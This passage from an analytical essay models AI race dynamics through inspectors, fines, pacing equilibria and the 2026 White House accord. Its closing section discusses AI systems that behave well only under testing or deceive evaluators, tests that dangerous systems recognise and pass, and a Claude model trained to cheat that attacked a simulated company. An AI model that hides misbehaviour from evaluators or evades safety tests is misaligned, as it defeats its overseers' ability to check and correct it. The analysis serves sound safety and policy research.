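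In this race, knowing more about capabilities increases the danger. A team that doesn't know where it stands chooses a moderate level of safety, but one that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, takes bigger risks. Verifying safety would show how careful each team is, not who is ahead, so this isn't an argument against it. But an inspection that also revealed how capable each system was could increase race pressure.

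Adding teams usually raises the risk too. With a µ of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, going from two teams to five raises it from 50% to 80%.

The model has no customers, insurers or licensing officials. A team's only reason to be careful is its own fear of disaster, and it gains nothing by proving to others that it is careful. The model therefore shows how a race can reduce safety, but not whether verification would prevent this. Testing that would require adding someone who can act on the results of a safety check.

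### An inspector who catches some unsafe work

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, and each chooses between safe and unsafe work. Unsafe work is faster, so an unsafe developer beats a safe one, while two developers that make the same choice each have an even chance of winning. If the winner worked unsafely, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

On average, two safe developers get 50 each. A developer that switches to unsafe work against a safe rival gets 70. If the rival is unsafe, a developer gets 35 by being unsafe too and nothing by being safe. Each developer therefore gets more from unsafe work whatever its rival does, so both choose it and end up with 35 instead of 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

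Now add an inspector who catches unsafe work with probability d before anyone receives the prize, and bars the culprit from the race. The inspector never accuses a safe developer, and catching one developer makes it no more or less likely that the inspector catches the other. An unsafe developer with a safe rival now wins only if the inspector misses it. Two safe developers will stay safe if

70(1 − d) ≤ 50, so d must be at least 2/7, or about 29%.

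A safe developer with an unsafe rival gets the full 100 if the inspector catches the rival, and otherwise nothing, which makes 100d on average. If both developers are unsafe, the inspector may miss both, with probability (1 − d)², and each then gets 35 on average. Or the inspector may catch only the rival, with probability d(1 − d), which leaves the other developer with 70. Added together, these give

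35(1 − d)² + 70d(1 − d) = 35(1 − d²)

Safe work is the better reply to an unsafe rival if

100d ≥ 35(1 − d²), so d must be at least about 32%.

| Chance of catching unsafe work | Safe, with a safe rival | Unsafe, with a safe rival | Safe, with an unsafe rival | Unsafe, with an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 70 | 0 | 35 |
| 20% | 50 | 56 | 20 | 33.6 |
| 30% | 50 | 49 | 30 | 31.9 |
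| 40% | 50 | 42 | 40 | 29.4 |

At 30%, each developer does best by matching what it expects the other to do, so they can end up both careful or both careless. Above 32%, a developer does better to be careful even if it is certain its rival will be careless.

Premise 6 can therefore hold with an inspector who misses about two-thirds of unsafe work. Such a weak check is enough because an expelled developer loses everything it raced for, and the prize goes to a careful rival that would otherwise have got nothing. For the same reason, the size of the prize doesn't matter. If the prize were 100,000, every number in the table would be a thousand times larger and the thresholds would stay the same. A huge prize can easily outweigh a certificate when a developer that fails the check loses only some sales, but not so easily when it loses the race.

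The thresholds depend on how dangerous developers believe unsafe work to be. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 10% expects 90 from beating a safe rival, so it stays safe only if the inspector catches at least 44% of unsafe work. The thresholds also depend on the price of safety. So far safe work has only been slower. If it also costs 10, two safe developers get 40 each, and the inspector has to catch 43% of unsafe work to keep them safe. If it costs 20, the inspector has to catch 57%. The cheaper safety is, the less unsafe work the inspector needs to catch, though how much real checks catch is an empirical question.

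### When a worse disaster doesn't help

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a terrible disaster often won't remove the need for an inspector, because everyone in the race bears the disaster, whoever causes it. Suppose that in the game there is no inspector, and each developer loses 200 in a disaster as well as any chance of the prize. A developer with an unsafe rival can expect to lose 25 if it is unsafe too (35 − 60). If it switches to safe work, it can expect to lose 60, because the rival will win and still has a 30% chance of causing the disaster. The risk of disaster is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the developer's choice. Both developers stay unsafe at an expected loss, and would do so even if the disaster were ten times worse.

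With a safe rival, however, switching to unsafe work would bring only 10 (70 − 60) instead of 50, so two safe developers would stay safe without an inspector. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar result in 2025 with a model of the moment before a race begins, when each side can still choose restraint. Tan's model covers a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to accelerate. The two models differ mainly in what a developer should expect of its rival, so evidence about rivals' conduct is very valuable.

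Bringing the inspector back also means that fear of the disaster again gives a developer a reason to work safely. If the inspector may remove the rival, the developer's own carelessness could be the only remaining cause of a disaster. With a loss of 200 at stake, catching 23% of unsafe work is enough to make safety the better reply to an unsafe rival, compared with 32% before.

Developers could also share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the race in *Racing to the Precipice* by having developers promise that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and its rivals value those causes as highly as winning themselves, the effective enmity halves. The team with a lead of 0.3 then chooses a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3. In the inspector's game, if the loser received 25 of the 100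 unless the inspector had barred that developer, catching 5% of unsafe work would be enough to keep two safe developers from switching to unsafe work. The weak point is that the winner might not keep its promise.

### Catching a developer too late

The inspector has to act before the winner takes the prize. If the inspector finds the unsafe work afterwards and can impose no penalty, a developer with a safe rival still gets 70 for being unsafe and 50 for being safe, even if the inspector finds every case.

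A fine can replace expulsion, but it has to be large. Assume the developer pays only if there has been no disaster. If an inspector catches 30% of unsafe work, the fine must be about 95, almost the whole prize, to keep two safe developers from switching to unsafe work. If the inspector catches only 10%, the fine must be 286, which the developer may be unable to pay. The fine also has to grow with the prize, whereas expulsion automatically takes away the whole prize.

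How quickly a violation is noticed also matters between countries. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) puts the chance that the first state to break an agreement wins the race at close to 50% if others notice quickly, and possibly much higher if it can build a lead in secret. Suppose winning is worth twice as much to a state as keeping the agreement, losing and catastrophe are worth nothing, and a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is then worth 0.8 times as much as keeping it if the state has a 50% chance of winning, and 1.44 times as much if the chance is 90%.

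Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how quickly others would have to notice. Two countries have agreed to pause AI development, and either can secretly resume. Nobody has the power to bar a cheat, so the other country can only restart its own programme. In Gan's example, the pause is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, cheating unnoticed is worth 3.2 and an open race is worth 1.0. If the other side discovers the cheating in time with probability p, cheating stops paying when

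1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) ≤ 2.5, so p must be at least about 32%.

The resemblance to the inspector's threshold is a coincidence, but in both games a check can deter cheating even though it usually misses it.

"In time" means before the cheating country has caught up with the leader. A country that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. But computing power keeps growing while development stands still, so a country that starts after two years needs less than six. Inspectors then have to look about twice as hard to have the same chance of catching it in time. In the example, by month 19 the monitoring required costs more than either country gains from the agreement. The agreement could last until nearly month 32 if monitoring cost half as much, but could never begin if monitoring cost twice as much.

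A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unattractive, but a country that cheats anyway, out of desperation or misjudgement, would still go undetected 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either side in the example would pay for. Even with good monitoring, both countries may race if each expects the other to.

### Safe developers who fail the check

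Gan assumes that every finding is true, and the inspector in the simpler game made no false accusations either. Real inspectors will sometimes bar a safe developer, which weakens the reward for being safe. Let f be the chance that a safe developer is barred. A safe developer with an unsafe rival wins only if the inspector catches the rival and clears the safe developer, so its average falls from 100d to 100d(1 − f). Two safe developers average 50(1 − f²) each.

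| Chance of barring a safe developer | Detection needed to keep two safe developers safe | Detection needed when the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29% | 32% |
| 10% | 29% | 34% |
| 20% | 31% | 38% |
| 30% | 35% | 41% |

The middle column rises slowly because when a check wrongly bars one safe developer, the other benefits. For the same reason, two safe developers would stay safe even if an inspector barred 40% of developers at random. Speed matters less when chance may remove the rival, just as race pressure disappears if a lottery picks the winner. But in 16% of those races the inspector would bar both developers, and nobody would get the system. The thresholds therefore understate the damage a bad check can do.

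### A race with sales along the way

Developers also earn money while they race. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, divide the race into rounds. In their main example, two developers share an income of 4 in each round, and finishing first brings a prize of 10,000. Safe work costs 1 per round. Unsafe work is faster by a factor s, which is 1.5 in the example, but a developer that never takes precautions loses everything with probability p. In each round, a developer working unsafely may also be caught and lose that round's income. Simulated developers tend to copy those that do better, and the model shows which strategy spreads.

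A short race of 100 rounds makes the prize worth about 100 a round, so income hardly matters. If everyone is safe, each developer gets half the prize. If everyone is unsafe, each gets the same half s times sooner, provided that it avoids a setback. Han and colleagues compare gains per round, so universal safety is better when

p > 1 − 1/s

Developers copy whatever benefits them individually, though. Over one race against a safe rival and one against an unsafe rival, a safe developer wins half a prize in total. An unsafe developer wins one and a half prizes, s times sooner, if it avoids a setback. Safety therefore spreads only when

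p > 1 − 1/(3s)

When s is 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, developers end up working unsafely, although they would all be better off if they all worked safely. With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 94% because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that wins.

The chance of discovery appears in neither formula. A developer that loses its share of one round's income can still win a much larger prize, so it carries on, even if one discovery costs it the income from many later rounds. In the inspector's game, a developer caught once loses the prize. For AI developers in a short race, losing some customers after a bad safety report would resemble the loss of income, while losing a licence would resemble expulsion. Losing customers might therefore change very little, however good the report.

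In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so developers earn most of their income from sales. With no chance of discovery, developers that are always safe do better than those that are never safe only if p is above 64%. With a 50% chance of discovery in each round, the safe developers do better at any level of risk. Customers who can recognise unsafe work are therefore enough to make safety the better strategy when the prize is small compared with sales, and premise 6 is then easy to meet.

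Han and colleagues also find that monitoring can do harm by discouraging fast work when the risk is low. But they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, and in the main model a setback hurts only the unsafe developer. The case for leaving fast developers alone is much weaker if most of the harm falls on people other than the developers. The model also leaves out false alarms, since only unsafe developers can lose income by being caught.

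Slowing an unsafe developer down works better than taking its income. In the model in Han, Pereira and colleagues' *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, safe developers can slow down unsafe ones, but they also slow themselves. If the punishment is severe enough to halt both, safety spreads throughout the range of conditions where it benefits everyone. Milder punishment may fail, and punishment can also suppress fast work that would have been worth its risk. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes punishing only developers that promised to be safe and broke their word, which still requires someone to notice the broken promise.

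### How people played the race

Simulated developers copy success mechanically, but people may not. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026) paired up online participants and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2.

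A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%.

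This greatly lowered expected scores in the 90% group, where two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 points each, compared with 59 for two who always chose Safe. To a player, a setback resembles an inspector confiscating the winnings after the race, so people may need more deterrence than the thresholds in the simple game imply. But the comparison is loose because the risk built up gradually. Someone who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds ran a risk of at most 10% and could take the whole prize from a rival who always chose Safe.

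Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's appetite for gambles would help predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Their main findings come from exploratory analyses, which are more likely to pick up chance patterns. The clearest finding is that players copied each other. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so.

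Players who fell behind also chose Unsafe more often. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lost ground raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This effect gives the study its title, but the evidence for it is weak. It is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out players' first choices. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that falling behind slightly lowered the odds of another. If the effect is real, developers that are losing a race may need the closest monitoring.

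The experiment had no inspector or customers, and its players were members of the public competing for a few pounds. But players saw their rival's choice after every round, so each player's safety record was fully visible. They still chose Unsafe more than half the time. A player who saw a rival choose Unsafe could not bar that rival or take away its sales, and the only available response was to choose Unsafe too.

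## What developers do with cheaper safety when speed still pays

Developers in the inspector's game could only choose between safe and unsafe work. Real developers also choose how fast to go, and one whose systems become safer may decide to speed up. Economists call it risk compensation when people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which offsets part of the improvement. A driver with better brakes, for example, may take a wet bend faster.

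Suppose a developer can work at three speeds. Working faster earns more if nothing goes wrong, but is more likely to end in a disaster that leaves the developer with nothing. Then a breakthrough in safety research halves the risk at every speed.

| Speed | Earnings without a disaster | Risk before | Average earnings before | Risk after | Average earnings after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60 | 10% | 54 | 5% | 57 |
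| Medium | 80 | 30% | 56 | 15% | 68 |
| Fast | 100 | 50% | 50 | 25% | 75 |

The breakthrough changes the developer's best choice from medium speed to full speed. The risk therefore falls from 30% to 25% instead of to 15%, so speeding up cancels two-thirds of the improvement. Speeding up could even make a disaster more likely than before the breakthrough. If the risk at full speed had been 62% at the start, halving it to 31% would still make full speed the best choice (69 against 68), and the risk would rise slightly, from 30% to 31%. The developer would be better off because it earns more, while strangers would bear the higher risk and earn nothing.

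How much developers give back depends on what speed earns them, and in a race it can earn them the prize.

### Three developers and one more month of delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers during the most dangerous stretch of AI development, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so each developer chooses only how much to put into capability research.

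Danger comes from using a capable system and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both dangers, and a year of research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. A developer that slows down reaches each level of capability with more of this knowledge, but also spends longer at that level. In the main example, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra time, so delay reduces the total risk.

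A catastrophe at any one of the three developers wipes out all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, one developer wins a prize worth half the industry's total value, and arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning. A developer a year ahead of both rivals has a 55% chance, compared with one third when all three are level.

Suppose the three developers consider taking one more month. Gan adds up the danger over time into a total called cumulative hazard, where a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Let V be how much this total falls if all three take the extra month.

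Under a common rule, which sets one pace for everybody, they all wait together. Nobody's chance of the prize changes, and the only cost is that the money arrives a month later. At an interest rate of 3% a year that costs 0.25%, so they accept the month if

V ≥ 0.25%

A developer that waits alone also gets its money later. In addition, its odds of winning the prize get worse, which costs it another 2.5% of what it can expect to earn. In return it gets only a third of the safety, because the other two developers carry on as before. It accepts the month if

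V/3 ≥ 0.25% + 2.5%, so V must be at least 8.25%, or about 8.3%.

A racing developer therefore requires 33 times as much added safety to accept a month's delay as the three would if they acted together. When the chance of catastrophe is 75%, developers under a common rule would wait a month to reduce it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while racing developers would wait only if a month's delay by all three reduced it by more than two points.

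In the main example, racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The common rule that suits them best cuts research to 0.06% of computing power, which delays the finish to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%. Enforcing a near-standstill for almost six years seems implausible. A common rule that could delay the finish by no more than 12 months would lower the risk only to 47%.

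These inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, then chose how strongly the prize rewards early arrival so that racing developers would put half their computing power into research. Gan therefore assumes a fast race and works out what could explain it. With a starting risk of 25%, a racing developer demands 1.7% instead of 8.3%, and the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. With a starting risk below about 12%, developers would not settle at the assumed speed whatever the reward for arriving early, because impatience alone would make them go faster. Many AI researchers would put the risk that low. The median estimates in the surveys Gan cites are 5% to 10%, although the surveys did not ask about an all-out race.

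### Safer research and faster developers

Gan also varies how much knowledge each month of safety research produces. Raising that amount is close to what people hope cheaper safety would do, except that nobody outside the companies can see or reward the result.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if speed stays the same | Risk when developers race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
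| As in the main example | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 59% | 4.3% |
| Doubled | 32% | 44% | 3.5% |

When safety research becomes 25% more productive, developers raise the share of computing power they devote to capability from 50% to 61%. When its productivity doubles, they raise the share to 95%, the maximum. Arriving early is just as valuable as before, but a month's delay now removes less danger because less remains. Across the whole table, the shift toward capability cancels between a quarter and a third of the safety improvement.

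So most of the improvement survives, and anyone who wants to make safety research more productive has good reason to continue, whether or not there is a race. But race pressure remains. Developers go faster in every row, and a race with safety research twice as productive is still far more dangerous than a common rule with no improvement in safety research.

Developers under the common rule also do a little more capability research as safety research improves, so racing isn't the only reason they speed up. Racing developers also raise capability research to 95% if the productivity of safety research falls by a quarter, because a month's wait then achieves too little to be worthwhile. The risk rises to 89%.

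A government might instead order every developer to do more safety research. Gan models this by raising safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power. Because returns diminish, five times the effort produces knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. If developers kept the same speed, the risk would be about 46% by Gan's formulas. Racing developers speed up, which raises the risk to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule with the same safety share.

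In that race the developers put the other 75% of their computing power into capability research and leave none for customers. No real company would do this, but customers bring in no money in Gan's model.

### A safety threshold that keeps rising

Gan's developers each pick one share and stick to it. Real companies watch one another and adjust, which can make restraint possible without a rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two developers that can change their speed at any moment to anything from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. The threshold represents how much capability the world can handle, given the progress of alignment research and of the institutions that deal with AI.

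There is no risk of disaster while the more capable system stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both developers' profits can happen at any time. Until a disaster happens, a developer's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks as its rival's capability grows.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing developer always moves at full speed. Pacing developers move along the threshold together at speed g when they are level. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader usually waits, unless safety is so far behind that the leader would lose too much by waiting. They ask which of these patterns is an equilibrium, in which neither developer could gain by changing only its own behaviour.

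A developer that paces advances at speed g instead of 1, so it gives up some growth. Let a be the rate at which a developer's own capability raises its profit and b the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. If both developers pace, each gives up (1 − g)(a − b) in growth, because its rival's slower progress also hurts it less. If only one paces, it gives up (1 − g)a. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing can last only if the danger above the threshold is at least the smaller of these amounts, and that racing is an equilibrium only if that danger is no more than the larger one.

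The table is based on the assumptions that a is 2, b is 1, and the danger is 0.3 per unit of time whenever anyone is above the threshold, no matter how far above.

| Speed of safety progress | Pacing needs a danger of at least | Racing needs a danger of at most | What happens at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

Faster safety progress favours pacing because a developer gives up less by staying on the threshold. Lower danger has the opposite effect. If safety progresses at 0.8 and better emergency shutdowns halve the danger from 0.3 to 0.15, the developers can no longer sustain pacing. Before the improvement, they could have moved along the threshold at no risk, but afterwards they race above it and face a persistent danger that will eventually cause a disaster.

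Cheaper safety can therefore help or hurt, depending on which kind gets cheaper. Alignment research that lets the world handle more capable systems raises the threshold faster. Backups, shutdown procedures and better defences against rogue systems may mainly reduce the danger of being above it. Much work probably does both, in which case the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

The table may also overstate the effect of faster safety progress, because in it the full danger begins the moment a developer crosses the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also consider danger that is zero at the threshold and grows in proportion to a developer's distance above it. When safety progresses almost as fast as developers can go, a racing developer pulls away from the threshold very slowly, so it adds little danger for a long time. The gain from racing shrinks, but so does the risk. Racing can therefore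 remain an equilibrium even when the speed of safety progress is arbitrarily close to the maximum speed of development. At the discount rate of 3 that they use in their figures, racing always remains an equilibrium if each unit of distance adds less than 4 to the danger.

Much depends on what a small overshoot would do. If a slightly too capable system could seize control immediately, the table is the better guide. If it would cause more and bigger accidents first, developers might race no matter how quickly safety improves.

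When racing and pacing are both possible, developers usually prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. In one numerical example, the rival never slows, and a leader that slows down until the rival catches up earns 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Even that small loss is enough to deter the leader from slowing down. Developers can still support pacing if they agree on a threat to race forever once either of them breaks away.

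The threat works only if the rival discovers the break quickly. In a variant where developers can hide a new system until they release it, the one that breaks away gains a lead before its rival notices. When the danger is moderate, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators inside the companies as one way to shorten the delay, but a cheap safety test might not shorten it at all.

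### How many developers are racing

In Gan's main example, two racing developers run a 53% risk of catastrophe, three run 75%, and four or five run 81%. With each extra rival, a developer has another competitor to beat. It also accounts for a smaller part of the danger, so its own restraint protects it less.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which developers divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more developers share the same total resources, more of those resources go into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives. Above a critical number of developers, they race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also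 hit a developer that had left the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

More resources for each developer always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety also depends on that critical number. The extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few developers, because each can do more safety work alongside its capability research, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. Cheaper safety frees up resources, so it might help an industry of two companies and harm an industry of ten, although the model does not directly cover a fall in the price of safety.

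If a safety certificate were so expensive that only the largest developers could afford it, fewer developers would remain in the race. In these models that reduces the risk, but it would also concentrate power over AI in two or three companies, a harm that neither model includes.

The two models seem to differ on what one careful developer can do. In Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' model, as the University of Chicago explains it, rivals should slow down too if one developer credibly promises to go slower.

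In Gan's main example, rivals also slow down, but not by much. If one of three developers slows to the pace set by the common rule, the others cut research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. This lowers the risk to 57%, achieving about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would. If the prize were smaller, rivals might respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

In earlier models, the effect of safety knowledge already depended on who had it and when. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study an international race to deploy a risky technology, in which a country can learn more by waiting. That knowledge is worth having only if the country has time to wait for it. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model developers that divide their spending between safety and performance, some of which receive subsidies.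 A large enough subsidy to a single developer could make disaster very unlikely, but subsidising a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often made the race more dangerous.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy the most capable models:

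- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

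The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". According to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the White House said in December that the companies would hire their external auditors by the end of the month. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

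Gan argues that none of this will slow the race, because the accord leaves every developer free to choose its speed. A racing developer gains as much as before from arriving a month earlier, so it still requires an 8.3% benefit from a month's delay. Writing the four layers into law would not change that gain. Audits could reduce the risk by getting developers to do more or better safety research, but the risk in the main example is 53.6% even with five times as much safety research.

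In Gan's model, the race slows only if developers face a common rule on speed or all publish their capability findings immediately. With immediate publication, each developer's research moves all of them forward together, so nobody can get ahead and each bears the full danger it adds. In practice, companies would publish late or keep their best findings secret, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

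The accord is also a poor test of the reversed explanation. It does not require companies to publish the audit results, so a hospital choosing between two systems may learn nothing from them, and audits cannot win customers who never see the results. The companies also hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did.

### What the models leave out

A defender of the reversed explanation can make the same complaint about the models. In Gan's model, a developer's chance of winning the prize depends only on when it arrives. In Fudenberg and Koh's, profit depends on capability, and customers pay as much for a system far above the safety threshold as for one below it. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, safety reduces the danger and delays arrival, but no buyer prefers a safer system. All three models vary how plentiful safety is, but proof of safety earns a developer nothing.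 Premise 6 is about what happens when that proof does earn something.

The objection is fair, because the models show that cheaper safety does not end a race by itself, but they cannot show that developers would race if customers rewarded proof. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expressed the defender's hope at the White House when he said, "Safety is how trust is earned." To test that hope, a model would need to include a value for trust.

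Gan's model can be extended to give a rough answer. Suppose outsiders can check safety perfectly, and each month a developer spends on extra safety work improves its odds of winning the prize by m. A month's head start improves its odds by about 7.5%, so a month's delay now costs it only the difference. The safety it demands from the month becomes

V ≥ 0.75% + 7.5% − m

The 0.75% is the cost of getting the money later, multiplied by three because a developer that waits alone gets only a third of the safety. The results follow from cases Gan has worked out.

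| Improvement in odds from a month of proven safety (m) | Safety demanded from a month's delay | Length of the dangerous period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.25% | 18 months | 75% |
| 3.75% | 4.5% | 29 months | 49% |
| 7.5% | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| 8% | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

Customers would offset the reward for speed only if they valued a month of proven safety as much as getting the system a month earlier. If they valued it slightly more than that, the effect would be the same as that of a common rule. If they valued it only half as much, the risk would still fall from 75% to 49%, nearly as low as under the common rule with a 12-month limit.

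A much smaller reward could stop developers from speeding up whenever safety research improves. If developers are rewarded for proof of safety, more productive research gives them more proof for each month of delay. At the racing speed, a 10% rise in productivity makes a month's delay about 2% less useful as protection, which lowers V by roughly 0.17 percentage points. If m were initially about 1.7%, the same rise would add 0.17 points to it, offsetting the fall in V and removing the incentive to speed up. This assumes that speed is still rewarding enough for developers to start from the same pace.

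The same idea works in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Developers race in the first row of their table, where safety progresses at half the maximum speed. Racing stops being an equilibrium once customers pay at least 70% less for any capability above the proven threshold, because the extra growth no longer makes up for the danger.

Nobody has measured m. People say they want more caution. In a September poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development. But poll respondents don't have to pay for that caution, and most of Ford's customers turned down a $9 seat belt. An inaccurate check would shrink m, as would customers who care only about their own safety.

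A convincing model would also have to include the source of the prize. If the prize comes from sales, customers can withhold it from a developer that can't prove its system is safe. But a developer may expect to win by using its best system in-house to build a better one before its rivals can. That developer doesn't need customers until the race is over, so its m is close to zero no matter how much the public would pay for safety, unless someone with authority over its internal work also demands proof.

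## How well alignment can be checked today, and at what cost

Customers can reward proof of safety only if somebody can produce it. Premise 4 holds that researchers can make safety cheap to check. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, wished that testing AI for safety were as simple as testing cars. Carmakers crash cars into walls, and the results give a fairly good idea of what would happen on the road. A fault they miss usually causes a handful of accidents and then a recall. He gave four reasons why a good test result may mean much less for AI.

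He named one of them after Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times in a row while many of his rivals failed drug tests. Investigators later concluded that Armstrong had doped throughout his career and run an unusually sophisticated operation to hide it. Similarly, an AI system that looks less deceptive after a change in training may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving people or at judging when they would catch it.

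An AI system may behave well in tests only because people can still change it or shut it down, and nobody can safely give it a real chance to take control to see what it does. King Lear has a similar problem in Shakespeare's play, where he gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him and they turn on him once they have it. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky adds the example of Volkswagen, whose engines activated their emissions controls only in the laboratory and produced up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. He guesses that regulators caught the company by testing its cars on the road and working out how the trick worked, and he doubts that either method would carry over to AI.

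Karnofsky also compared the safety research of 2022 to studying human medicine using only lab mice, since AI systems were still too weak to deceive and manipulate people in the ways that worried him. Finally, he compared AI systems far more capable than people to extraterrestrials. Nobody has experience with such systems, and methods that worked on weaker ones might fail on them without anyone noticing.

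The lab mice problem has eased, as he expected, but the other three problems remain. Today's systems misbehave often enough to study, and researchers can also deliberately produce ones that misbehave. Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat at its tasks. That version attacked a simulated copy of the AI company Hugging Face in 38% of test runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did so.

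### What a clean record proves

Even if a system never tries to fool anyone, tests struggle to rule out rare failures. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that its system fails less than once in a million uses. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials would be 0.999999ⁿ. The developer needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

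0.999999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least about 3 million.

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a million trials, a developer needs about 3 million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure. Three million short questions at a cent each would cost only $30,000. But if each trial is a 20-hour job that the system does on its own, a developer running 10,000 of them at once would need 250 days. A system that passed this test might still fail up to a thousand times a day if it handled a billion requests a day.

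The trials also have to resemble the system's real work, because testing it on three million cooking questions would not show what it would do with a company's passwords.

A second calculation covers tests that separate dangerous systems from safe ones. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 systems are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of them but wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. Now suppose that the dangerous systems recognise the test and behave safely during it, so that it catches only 20% of them.

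| | Dangerous systems that pass | Sound systems that pass | Chance that a system that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Test catches 80% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Test catches 20% | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |

The weaker test is barely better than none, and it still rejects 45 sound systems. It also makes being careful unprofitable. In the first section's example, a careful company spent 35 and could gain 50 if outsiders believed its system was the safer one. A sound system passes the better test 75 percentage points more often than a dangerous one, so being careful raises the company's expected gain by 37.5, slightly more than it spent. With the weaker test, the gap is 15 points and the increase is only 7.5.

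A buyer would have trouble telling which of these tests a system had passed, because about 88% of all systems pass the better one and 94% pass the weaker one. The only direct way to learn how many dangerous systems a test catches is to try it on systems already known to be dangerous.

### Automated audits

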